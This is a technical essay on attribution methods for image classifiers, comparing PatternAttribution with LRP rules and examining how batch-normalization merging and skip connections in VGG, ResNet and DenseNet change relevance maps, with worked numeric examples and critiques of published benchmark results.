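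Under LRP's z-rule or z+ rule, a neuron's shares depend on its inputs for the current image, whereas under PatternAttribution they are constant once the patterns have been fitted. An image can then influence its own map only through the neurons it activates, the inputs that max-pooling selects, and the size of the score. Because the shares are fixed, the method needs little computation, with one backward pass per map and no divisions. However, the map also depends on the images used for fitting. If an engineer refits the patterns on medical scans instead of holiday photographs, the maps can change even though the network has not.

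### The VGG-16 experiments

Kindermans's team tested the idea on a pretrained VGG-16. They fitted patterns for all its neurons on the first half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. To score an estimator $S$, they measured how well the remainder $x - S(x)$ still predicts the neuron's output:

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \; \mathrm{corr}\left(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\right).$$

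A high value means that little information about the output remains outside the estimated signal. Finding the best $v$ is a regression problem, which they solved on the second half of the training images. This took about 24 hours per estimator. They computed the final scores on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in either step.

Random directions removed almost no correlation. Filter directions removed some in the first layer but did little better than random ones in the higher layers. The learned patterns removed far more throughout. The linear and two-component estimators were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers. In the three fully connected layers, the two-component estimator was best, and the linear one left considerable correlation.

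The failure of the filter directions is the most convincing part of this experiment. It shows that, as the two-input example predicts, the weights in most of VGG-16 do not point along the signal. The success of the patterns is less surprising, because they were fitted to minimize much the same correlation that the score measures. Using separate images guards against overfitting but does not remove this overlap between the fitting objective and the score.

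The score also provides no evidence against the z-rule, which treats the whole input as signal. The remainder is therefore zero, and there is nothing to correlate. Yet *Learning how to explain neural networks* cites the experiment as evidence that LRP misses the true signal.

The second experiment tested whole maps by removing regions of the image, using 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels as in the earlier study by Samek and colleagues. The team filled each patch with its average colour instead of random colours, and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class after each step.

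The probability fell fastest for the two-component estimator, by a large margin. The z-rule came second, slightly ahead of the filter directions. The linear estimator beat only a random order.

The linear patterns scored far better than the filter directions on the correlation measure but produced worse maps. A good score evidently doesn't guarantee a faithful map, even though the team designed the measure to identify good estimators. Since the linear and two-component estimators scored alike in nearly all the convolutional layers, the difference between their maps probably arises largely in VGG-16's three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has only one such layer, with no ReLU after it, so the two-component estimator may help less in that network. The VGG-16 result doesn't show whether it does.

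The comparison with LRP was narrow as well. It included only the z-rule, although the z+ and αβ-rules were established alternatives by 2017. The z-rule here amounts to gradient times input, so the experiment leaves open whether PatternAttribution would have beaten a well-chosen composite of LRP rules. The paper also showed maps for six randomly chosen photographs. PatternAttribution gave the crispest heatmaps, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and PatternNet recovered colours close to the original.

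### A test with a known answer

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, later compared PatternAttribution with several LRP rules on a task where they could work out the correct map. They generated 65 × 65 pixel images of circular and square frames and trained a small convolutional network to decide which shape covered more pixels. With 450,000 training images, the network reached slightly over 99% accuracy. In the correct map for the answer "square", the pixels of square frames should count for that answer and those of circular frames against it, relative to a blank image.

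They reported how closely the maps correlated with this answer on individual examples:

| Method | Correlation with the correct map |
|---|---|
| Composite: z-rule in fully connected layers, z+ rule in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| z-rule | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| z+ rule | 0.1–0.2 |

PatternAttribution found the frames but gave positive relevance to all of them, including those that counted against the decision. When Mamalakis and colleagues used it to explain the rejected class, whose score was negative, it gave all the frames negative relevance. Although designed to separate signal from distractor, it failed to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The composite performed better and took less computation because it needs no fitting.

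Another part of the study favoured the patterns. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which gave the frames the value 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the network's predictions stayed the same. The z-rule, the z+ rule and their composite assign no relevance to an input of zero, so only the outlines of the frames appeared in their maps. The maps from PatternAttribution hardly changed, as expected of a method based on covariances, which don't depend on where the scale's zero point lies. This is an advantage for scientific data, where the zero point may depend on the choice of unit, such as Celsius or Kelvin.

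The network was tiny compared with ImageNet classifiers, and binary drawings are very different from photographs. The "correct" map also describes the task rather than the network, which could have solved the task another way. Still, a correlation of 0.4 is poor for a method that its inventors presented as theoretically sound, especially on a problem far simpler than VGG-16's.

### Beyond VGG

Alber, Lapuschkin, Kindermans and colleagues released the first reference implementation of both methods in a software library, described in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018). They reported that the library could fit patterns on ImageNet in less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so computing time was no longer much of an obstacle. The library's documentation covered VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet, two Inception networks and two versions of NASNet. Not every method worked on every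 network, and the paper's overview figure has blank spaces where a method did not yet support an architecture.

Ready-made patterns were scarcer. An early guide to iNNvestigate provides them for its VGG-16 example and tells users to fit their own for other data. *PatternNet and PatternLRP*, a notebook.community tutorial for a separate implementation, also loads ready-made patterns for VGG-16. It refers readers to an example on the small CIFAR-10 images to learn how to fit them.

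*Restricting the Flow* (2020) compares attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It uses VGG-16 patterns obtained from Kindermans's team, and it reports no PatternAttribution results for ResNet-50 because the researchers' implementation did not support skip connections. Sixt and colleagues found that the patterns in almost all layers of VGG-16 lean strongly towards a single direction, which makes PatternNet's maps prone to becoming alike. They acknowledge that their explanation of why the same happens to PatternAttribution is based on a single set of patterns.

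The evidence about learned patterns on large image networks, both favourable and unfavourable, therefore comes mostly from VGG-16, including the original faithfulness result and the later finding of a common direction. It doesn't show whether patterns fitted on other images, or with the other version of the formula, would behave the same way. None of these studies reports a faithfulness result on ResNet that would show whether PatternAttribution works better or worse than LRP.

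*Learning how to explain neural networks* analyzes only linear neurons, ReLUs, max-pooling and softmax. It leaves open the questions that batch normalization and skip connections raise about fitting the patterns. Alber wrote that the code either carries over to newer architectures or is easy to adapt, but adapting the code is easier than answering these questions.

Alber pointed out that a convolution and the batch normalization after it can count as one component or two, and that the effect of this choice on explanations was unknown. Batch normalization multiplies a neuron's output by a constant, so with the linear estimator, merging the two layers multiplies the weights by that constant and divides the pattern by it. This leaves the product of weights and pattern unchanged, and PatternAttribution uses only that product.

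The choice does matter for the two-component estimator, because that estimator depends on when the neuron is active. Suppose the outputs of a convolution range from 4 to 8 and batch normalization subtracts their average of 6. Before normalization every output is positive, so an estimator fitted at that point treats the neuron as always active. But the ReLU comes after normalization and switches the neuron off for roughly half of the inputs. Fitting the patterns to the merged layer avoids this mistake.

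Merging does not help with skip connections. A standard ResNet block adds the skip connection's activations to the output of its last convolution before applying a ReLU, so the sign of the convolution's output no longer determines whether anything passes through. The addition also needs a pattern, and the linear formula would give each path a fixed share. If the two paths vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, even for an image in which the skip path carries nearly all of the activation.

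Software support has since shrunk. iNNvestigate "temporarily" removed PatternNet and PatternAttribution in version 2.0.0, the rewrite for TensorFlow 2, according to its changelog. A request to bring PatternAttribution back has been on the issue list since August 2022. The package page for version 2.1.2 still marks PatternNet as unavailable and no longer lists PatternAttribution, but still lists LRP.

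## Why does batch normalization change the explanation?

Alber asks whether a convolution and the batch normalization after it count as one component or two. This also matters for LRP, because merging the two can change the relevance map even though it leaves every prediction unchanged.

### One function, two maps

The neuron used above to compare the LRP rules had inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, and output 1. Call this output $u$, and suppose that a batch normalization layer subtracts a mean of 3, multiplies by 2 and adds 5:

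$$y = 2(u - 3) + 5 .$$

For $u = 1$ this gives $y = 1$, so the relevance to be divided is still 1.

The simplest treatment bypasses the normalization and hands the relevance of $y$ to $u$ unchanged. The z-rule then gives the two inputs (3, −2). Alternatively, one can substitute $u = x_1 - x_2$ and multiply out:

$$y = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1 .$$

This is a single neuron with weights 2 and −2 and a bias of −1. For every input, it computes the same $y$ as before, but its contributions are now 6, −4 and −1. The z-rule therefore assigns relevance 6 and −4 to the inputs and −1 to the bias.

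A third option is to treat the normalization as a layer of its own, with the contributions $2u = 2$, −6 and 5. Under the z-rule, $u$ receives 2, and passing this through the neuron below gives (6, −4) again. The z+ rule counts only the positive terms, 2 and 5, so $u$ receives 2/7 of the relevance and the other 5/7 is lost to the shift. If the engineer first adds the two constants to make −1, $u$ receives all of the relevance under the z+ rule.

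| Treatment of the normalization | z-rule | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Separate layer with constants −6 and 5 | (6, −4) | (0.29, 0) |
| Merged with the neuron | (6, −4) | (1, 0) |

The z-rule is consistent as long as every layer follows it, because it then equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Bypassing the normalization breaks this equivalence because it ignores the scale and shift.

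In general, write the normalization as $y = su + c$. Under the z-rule, merging multiplies the relevance that each input would receive from a bypass by

$$\frac{su}{su + c},$$

which is 2 in the example. For one neuron this changes only the size of the numbers. A real layer has many thousands of neurons, with a different $s$ and $c$ for each channel and a different $u$ at each position. The factors therefore differ, and the map changes in shape as well as strength.

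Under the z+ rule, the sign of the scale matters most. A positive scale keeps the signs of the weights, so merging changes only the bias's share, but a negative scale reverses every sign. For example, $y = -2(u - 3) - 3$ also equals 1 at $u = 1$, but the merged neuron has contributions −6 and 4 and a bias of 3. The z+ rule gives 4/7 to the second input and nothing to the first, whereas a bypass gives everything to the first.

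### Should the way a network is built matter?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed that two networks should have identical explanations if they give the same output for every input. Under this axiom, called implementation invariance, batch normalization should not change the explanation if it leaves the network's outputs the same. They found that most known attribution methods violated at least one of their two axioms, implementation invariance and sensitivity. Montavon (2019), in *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations*, computed relevance for two implementations of the same function and obtained very different results.

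Methods that use only the gradient of the whole function automatically satisfy the axiom of implementation invariance. The z+, αβ- and γ-rules give this up in exchange for less noisy maps, so their explanations can depend partly on how the function is implemented.

A difference in explanation is harder to defend when the two versions of a network compute the same outputs. Engineers routinely merge batch normalization into neighboring layers before they deploy a network. *Accelerating HEVC Intra Partitioning via a CNN-Hierarchical Attention Transformer Hybrid* (2026), a paper on video compression, does so to avoid a redundant step and save memory bandwidth. If one team computed LRP maps on the training version of a classifier and another used the deployed version, they could reach different explanations of the same decision.

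Canonization avoids this disagreement by rewriting both versions into the same form before applying any rule, but it doesn't make LRP implementation invariant in general. Take a network with nonnegative inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that outputs $x_1$. A second network computes $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_2$ in a hidden layer and outputs $a_1 - a_2$, which is also $x_1$. For the input (3, 2), both output 3. The z+ rule gives (3, 0) for the first network and (1.8, 1.2) for the second, because it assigns all the relevance to $a_1$ and then divides it between both inputs. Canonization doesn't remove this difference, because neither network has a batch normalization layer to merge.

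In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested a related requirement, which they call input invariance. They added a constant to the input data without changing the model's predictions, and the explanations from many methods changed. Mamalakis and colleagues later ran a version of the same test by subtracting 1 from every pixel in drawings of frames.

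If both inputs to the example neuron drop by 1, to 2 and 1, the output is still 1, and the bias needs no adjustment because the weights add up to zero. But the z-rule now gives (2, −1) instead of (3, −2). The z-rule can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still fail the input-shift test, while the gradient passes both.

Batch normalization applies this kind of shift inside the network. When it comes before a convolution, it subtracts a mean from the activations, though adjusting the convolution's bias could have the same effect. The result of any rule that multiplies by the activation then depends on whether the rule uses the value before or after the subtraction.

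### Merging the layers

Write a trained batch normalization layer as

$$\mathrm{BN}(u) = s(u - m) + t, \qquad s = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v + \delta}},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance stored during training, $g$ and $t$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own set of these numbers.

VGG (in its batch-normalized version), ResNet and EfficientNet normalize directly after a convolution. If the convolution has weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$, the merged layer has

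$$w'_{ij} = s_j w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = s_j (b_j - m_j) + t_j .$$

With $s = 2$, $m = 3$, $t = 5$ and no original bias, this gives the weights 2 and −2 and the bias −1 from the example.

Other networks normalize before the convolution. The constants then belong to the inputs, and their shifts add up in the new bias:

$$w'_{ij} = s_i w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} (t_i - s_i m_i).$$

With the second order, the formula for $b'_j$ doesn't hold near the edges of a padded image. Convolutions usually pad their input with a border of zeros so that the filter can also be applied at the edges. The network adds this border after the normalization, so the border doesn't receive the shift $t$. Part of the sum in the formula is therefore missing near an edge, and no single bias is right for the whole image.

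*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which normalization adds 1 to each value of a 3 × 3 input, and a 2 × 2 filter of ones then slides over the padded result. The shift contributes 4 in the middle of the output, where the filter covers four shifted values, but only 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners. Replacing the shift with a constant bias of 4 would change the top-left output from 2 to 5.

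They solve this by sending an image made up only of the shift through the original convolution and using the result as a bias that varies with position. This bias doesn't depend on the photograph, so it needs to be computed only once. But a standard convolutional layer can't store it, so the software has to add it separately.

Zennit, an LRP library described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), uses components called canonizers to merge the layers automatically before it applies a composite. The normalization layer stays in the network, but the canonizer resets its constants so that the layer returns its input unchanged.

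### Early attempts

In 2019, Lucas Hui and Alexander Binder looked for a better rule instead of merging the layers. They tried rules on MobileNet (a compact network for phones), ResNet and DenseNet, and several obvious choices among the published rules did poorly. They then designed a rule specifically for batch normalization. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* reports that this rule performed more robustly across the three architectures.

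With the ε-rule on the normalization layers, Hui and Binder also found artifacts in their maps that they traced to training in MobileNet and to layer design in ResNet. One of these observations led them to modify a ResNet, which then learned faster early in training. An odd pattern in a map can come from the network or from the rule. If changing the network in response to the pattern has a measurable effect, that is some evidence that the pattern came from the network.

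*Breaking Batch Normalization* (Mathilde Guillemot and colleagues) compares merging with bypassing, using the z+ rule in the hidden layers and the bounded-pixel rule at the input. The test networks were small classifiers for the handwritten digits of MNIST, a seven-convolution network for CIFAR-10 with 93.78% accuracy, and a pretrained VGG-16 with batch normalization for ImageNet.

On the digits, the two treatments gave nearly the same maps, except that merging reduced the relevance inside the loops of a 0 or a 9. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, merging made the object stand out more clearly from the background. In a cluttered ImageNet scene, for example, the bypass map also highlighted things other than the tape players, while the merged map mostly left them out.

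The merging formula suggests that the explanation changes because of neurons that may be active mainly through a large positive shift, with little evidence for them in the image. Under the z+ rule, bypassing batch normalization passes all of such a neuron's relevance to the layer below, whereas after merging, the bias absorbs most of it. If many neurons in plain background areas are like this, merging will clear the background of relevance, but the pixel relevances will no longer add up to the class score.

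Guillemot and colleagues judged the maps only by eye. They expected a good map to show an object's contours in strong red against a white background, whether or not the network relied on the background. They acknowledged that a numerical measure would make the comparison more reliable.

Guillemot and colleagues also warned against using LRP on fully connected layers combined with batch normalization. On MNIST, a fully connected network without normalization gave usable maps. Two similar networks with normalization classified digits about equally well, at 97.4% and 98.3% accuracy, but their maps highlighted the whole centre of the image whether the normalization was merged or bypassed. They suggested that this might be because the digits are always in the centre, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network without normalization learned from the same centred digits.

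The researchers who gave the warning noted that it rests on one very simple dataset. The warning also has little relevance to most of the large image networks discussed here, which use batch normalization mainly with convolutions.

They also observed that, on MNIST, relevance covered the whole digit in the convolutional network without normalization but only the outline in the one with normalization. The two networks were trained separately and may have learned to rely on different pixels, so the difference doesn't show that normalization distorts the relevance map.

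### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

DenseNet is harder to rewrite because each layer applies normalization, then a ReLU, then a convolution, and passes the result to all later layers in the block. A Zennit developer explained in the GitHub discussion *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision* that one convolution therefore feeds several normalization layers, each with its own constants, and one normalization layer takes input from several convolutions. The normalization layers cannot be merged into the preceding convolution, because that convolution would need several sets of weights at once. The developer wrote that LRP did not work correctly on DenseNet without a canonizer, and that using the ε-rule for the normalization layers was only slightly better.

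Merging forwards is blocked by the ReLU, so Pahde and colleagues swap the order of the ReLU and the normalization. To see how this works, rewrite the normalization as

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = s(x - \theta), \qquad \theta = m - \frac{t}{s} .$$

The number $\theta$ is the input at which the normalization outputs zero. The ReLU passes a value on when $\mathrm{BN}(x) > 0$, which means $x > \theta$ for a positive scale and $x < \theta$ for a negative one. In all other cases it outputs 0, which is also the value of $\mathrm{BN}(\theta)$. A thresholded ReLU can therefore make the decision before the normalization:

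$$T(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } x > \theta, \\ x & \text{if } s < 0 \text{ and } x < \theta, \\ \theta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x)) = \mathrm{BN}(T(x))$ for every $x$. The normalization now sits directly before the convolution, and the second merging formula applies.

For negative scales, Pahde and colleagues print the condition as $x < -\theta$, which appears to be a sign error. With $s = -1$, $m = 0$ and $t = 1$, the normalization is $1 - x$ and the threshold is 1, so an input of 0 should give an output of 1. But 0 fails the printed condition, $x < -1$, so it is replaced with 1 and the output is 0. This may be only a misprint, since the same error in the software would change the network's predictions.

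The swap preserves the output but can change the relevance. An inactive ReLU outputs 0 in the original network and receives no relevance under the z-rule, but in the rewritten network it outputs $\theta$. Suppose $s = 1$, $m = 0$ and $t = 2$, so that $\theta = -2$, and let the input be −3 and the next weight 1. The original contribution is 0. After the rewrite, the neuron contributes −2 and the merged bias contributes +2. These cancel in the output, but the z-rule assigns relevance to each separately, so an inactive neuron can now receive relevance.

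A network can also have more than one canonical form, as DenseNet does. Each DenseNet layer contains two convolutions, each preceded by its own normalization and ReLU. The first convolution feeds only the second normalization, so an engineer can merge that normalization backwards into the first convolution or forwards, across the ReLU, into the second. *Densenet canonizations*, a proposed addition to Zennit, offers both versions. According to its description, the two versions implement the same function differently and both remove the artifacts from the maps, but merging backwards where possible seems to score better.

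This weakens the theoretical case for canonization. If two legitimate rewrites give different maps, and researchers choose between them by test score, then the canonical form is one more setting to tune, like ε or γ.

### How much does canonization change the scores?

*Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) was the first paper to test canonization quantitatively, and it reported benefits for rule-based methods on batch-normalized versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Pahde and colleagues extended the comparison to EfficientNet and DenseNet. They computed maps for pretrained networks with and without canonization, using up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

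They used three methods. Excitation Backprop applies the z+ rule throughout. The other two are composites that apply the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and either the z+ rule or the α2β1 rule in the convolutional layers. They measured faithfulness by AOPC, blurring regions instead of filling them with random colours. The table gives the AOPC scores before and after canonization, where higher is better.

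| Network | z+ rule throughout | z+ rule and ε-rule | α2β1 and ε-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
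| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.32 |

Only DenseNet improves clearly with all three methods. ResNet-18 doesn't change, and ResNet-50 improves only with the z+ rule throughout. VGG-16 improves only slightly. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little.

With α2β1, EfficientNet-B0 scores considerably worse after canonization. Pahde and colleagues found the same drop on PASCAL VOC 2012, from 0.18 to 0.11, and on MS COCO, another collection of everyday scenes, from 0.21 to 0.11. They conclude that α2β1 is a poor choice for EfficientNet. But before canonization, α2β1 had the highest score of the three methods on both ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, so the rule alone can't explain the poor result. The cause is still unexplained.

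A second measure of faithfulness doesn't always agree with AOPC. It replaces random sets of pixels and measures how well their total relevance correlates with the change in output. For ResNet-50 with α2β1, this correlation fell from 0.04 to 0.01 after canonization, while AOPC stayed at 0.37. Both correlations are too close to zero to show much about either version of the map.

The effect on localization was more consistent. With α2β1, the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on VGG-16, from 0.69 to 0.75 on ResNet-18 and from 0.68 to 0.81 on DenseNet-121, but fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on EfficientNet-B0. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, so a map that always favours the centre would also score well. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated the test on PASCAL VOC, where objects are less centred, and all four changes went in the same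 direction.

Canonization moved ResNet-18's maps towards the object but did not make them more faithful by the perturbation test. Someone who judged the maps by eye, as Guillemot and colleagues did, would probably have called this an improvement.

Pahde and colleagues also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. For DenseNet-121 with α2β1, this sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.28, a large improvement, but it rose slightly for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Before canonization, many DenseNet maps concentrated on small clusters of pixels, so they scored well for sparseness despite their low faithfulness.

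One result for DenseNet was the opposite. With the composite of the z+ and ε-rules, the similarity between the map for the original class and the map for a random other class rose from 0.39 to 0.48, so the maps depended less on the class. Pahde and colleagues argue that maps that focus on the object will look alike for different classes. That may be true, but maps that ignore the class would also look alike, so the similarity score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

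A partly independent check comes from a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, where masks mark the objects needed for each answer. On complex questions, canonization raised the share of relevance on these objects from 0.79 to 0.86 with a composite made for this network. With Excitation Backprop, it lowered the share from 0.82 to 0.77. Faithfulness hardly changed in either case.

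The size of all these effects depends on how the normalization layers are handled without canonization. The composites specify rules only for convolutional and fully connected layers. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a rule overwrites a layer's gradient, so a normalization layer without a rule would presumably keep its ordinary gradient and multiply the relevance by its scale. In the one-neuron example, the z+ rule would then give (2, 0), twice the relevance available to distribute.

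If this was the baseline, DenseNet's large gains may partly reflect how badly the untreated version worked. Pahde and colleagues also used a separate canonizer to make skip connections visible to LRP. If they applied it only to the canonized networks, some of the gain may come from that canonizer. Their experiments don't compare merging with a deliberate bypass or with a dedicated rule like Hui and Binder's, so they are stronger evidence for treating batch normalization in some way than for merging in particular.

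## How should relevance be divided at a skip connection?

Pahde and colleagues used a separate canonizer for skip connections. It turns the addition at the end of each ResNet block into its own layer, so a rule can divide the relevance between the two paths that meet there. The canonizer doesn't determine which rule to use, and that choice has to be made for 8 additions in ResNet-18 and 16 in ResNet-50.

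### Two paths into one sum

In ResNet-50, the main path of a block has three convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution combines neighbouring positions, and another 1 × 1 convolution increases the number of channels again. Batch normalization follows each convolution, and a ReLU follows the first two. The third ReLU comes after the addition.

In 12 of the 16 blocks, the skip path is an identity path, which passes the block's input on unchanged. The other four blocks change the number of channels, so their skip paths use a 1 × 1 convolution, called a projection, to match the input to the output's shape. Three of the four projections also halve the width and height of the grid by reading only every second position.

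An identity path cannot carry negative values because its input comes from a ReLU, but the main path can, because it has no ReLU between its last normalization and the addition. Suppose the identity path carries 4 and the main path carries −3, so that their sum is 1, and suppose the relevance of that sum is also 1.

| Division | Skip path | Main path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to signed values | 4 | −3 | 1 |
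| Equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| In proportion to absolute values | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |

All three divisions conserve relevance. Signed division is the z-rule applied to a neuron with two weights of 1. It shows that the main path lowered the sum, and it preserves the equivalence between the z-rule and gradient times input. But it magnifies relevance. Three such blocks in a row would turn a relevance of 1 into 64 along the skip paths, balanced by negative relevance elsewhere.

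Equal division can't magnify relevance, but it ignores the activations, so a path that delivers 0 still receives half the relevance. Division by absolute value uses the size of the activations but ignores their sign. If the skip path delivers 4, the main path receives 3/7 of the relevance whether it delivers −3 or +3, even though the sum is 1 in the first case and 7 in the second. Bach and colleagues' counterexample to conservation used the same kind of division.

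The best choice also depends on the rule used in the convolution below. For example, the main path's −3 could come from two inputs to its last convolution, with A raising the sum by 2 and B lowering it by 5.

| Division at the sum | Rule in the last convolution | Skip path | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | z-rule | 4 | 2 | −5 |
| Signed | z+ rule | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Equal | z+ rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
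| Absolute | z+ rule | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| None, addition merged into the convolution | z+ rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Signed division combined with the z+ rule gives A negative relevance, although A raised the sum. The main path receives −3, and the z+ rule passes all of it to A, the only input with a positive contribution. Equal and absolute division avoid this error. The last row shows the result of treating the addition and the convolution as a single layer, which is valid because no ReLU separates them, and dividing the relevance among all positive contributions at once.

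### How existing software treats the sum

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed dividing relevance according to absolute value. They argued that conventional LRP does not fully consider skip connections and lacks support for networks that contain them, but available software does support such networks.

Zennit replaces the addition in each ResNet block with an explicit sum layer so that a rule can be attached. Its LRP composites then apply signed division through a rule called Norm, described in Zennit as essentially the ε-rule with a fixed stabilizer. The script *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py*, which prepares ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 for LRP, does much the same with a stabilizer of one millionth. Some of Zennit's composites and the script's default settings use the z+ rule in the convolutions, so both tools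 can produce the sign error in the table.

Researchers had also been using LRP on ResNets for years. In 2019, Hui and Binder traced artifacts in their ResNet maps to layer design, and the 2020 pixel-flipping comparison described earlier included LRP maps of ResNet-50, which did much better than a random order. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* uses LRP maps during training, penalizing relevance in the background to teach a ResNet or DenseNet to ignore it. The maps use the ε-rule in every layer after the first, which again means signed division at an addition. The paper reports that training converged even for very deep networks, and that a penalty on gradient times input worked less reliably.

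Relevance could also be divided equally between the two paths. Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* shows how to explain ResNet-18 without a canonizer and describes the result as attributing the two paths equally. With no rule for the addition, however, Zennit uses the ordinary gradient, which passes in full to both paths. Each path therefore receives all the relevance instead of half, which multiplies the total by 256 over the 8 blocks of ResNet-18. The heatmap looks the same, because every route from the score to a pixel passes through all 8 additions and is scaled by the same factor, but the values no longer add up to the class score.

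Otsuki and colleagues concede that the original LRP can handle identity paths. Their remaining objection concerns skip paths that change the size of the grid. But the projection on these paths is an ordinary convolution followed by batch normalization, and their own method explains it with the z+ rule, like any other convolution. Their more useful contribution is an experiment that compares ways of dividing the relevance.

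### Testing division by absolute value

Otsuki and colleagues used the z+ rule in the convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers and bypassed batch normalization. They tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and another that they trained on Caltech-UCSD Birds, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They drew 1,000 images from each dataset, with the same number from every class.

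The main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score, with removed pixels set to zero. The table gives all scores in percent. Grad-CAM, one of the methods compared, weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and sums the channels into a coarse map. Score-CAM produces a similar map but weights each channel by its effect on the class score when used to mask the image.

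| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP baseline | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Guided Backprop | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Score-CAM | 48.8 | 13.3 | 35.5 | 45.7 |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

Ordinary LRP scores close to zero on ResNet-50, but so do integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, which have no difficulty with the addition at a skip connection. The low score is therefore weak evidence that ordinary LRP is almost useless on this network. All three methods produce fine-grained maps and have better deletion scores than Grad-CAM. They score worse on insertion, probably because scattered pixels on a blank background don't form a recognizable object, whereas a coarse map restores whole patches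 of the photograph.

The baseline LRP used the ε-rule. In an appendix, Otsuki and colleagues also tried a mixture, with the ε-rule above the eighth block and the z+ rule below it, and the baseline again scored 1.1. The same mixture raised their own method's score from 54.5 to 64.4. They call this a slight improvement, although it is nearly three times the largest difference between their ways of dividing relevance.

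They tested equal division and division by absolute value, each with and without relevance on the identity paths. When the identity paths received none, all the relevance in those 12 blocks went through the main path. The scores below are fractions, so 0.545 corresponds to 54.5 in the previous table.

| Division | Identity paths receive relevance | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
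| Equal | No | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Absolute | No | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Equal | Yes | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Absolute | Yes | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Ignoring the skip path in three quarters of the blocks worsens the score by only 0.007 compared with equal division. If neglecting skip connections were the main reason for the baseline's score of 1.1, the difference should have been much larger. The experiment also omits signed division, the standard choice in software, so it can't show whether absolute division is better than the method it was meant to replace.

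### Rounding to eight levels

Heat quantization, a step Otsuki and colleagues apply before scoring a map, contributes more to the result than how relevance is divided. They split the range between the map's lowest and highest values into eight levels of equal width and replace each pixel's relevance with the value of its level. They introduced the step because relevance was too concentrated in irrelevant regions.

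In their test of rounding, the method scored 0.376 without it, about as good as Grad-CAM's 0.371, and 0.510 with it. The 0.510 score matches the versions that send no relevance through the identity paths. They report no unrounded score for the final version, which may do somewhat better than 0.376.

The insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and rounding changes this order by creating ties. If the relevance in a map runs from 0 to 80, every pixel below 10 falls into the lowest level. This can be most of the image if a few pixels have extreme values. The order within a level depends on the sorting routine. A routine that leaves tied pixels in their original order would restore them row by row, in connected strips, which should improve the insertion score for reasons unrelated to relevance.

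Otsuki and colleagues do not describe rounding the maps of the other methods. The baseline LRP map is as fine-grained as their own, so it might also have gained from rounding. The gap between 1.1 and 54.5 therefore reflects the propagation rule, the division at the sum and, apparently, the rounding.

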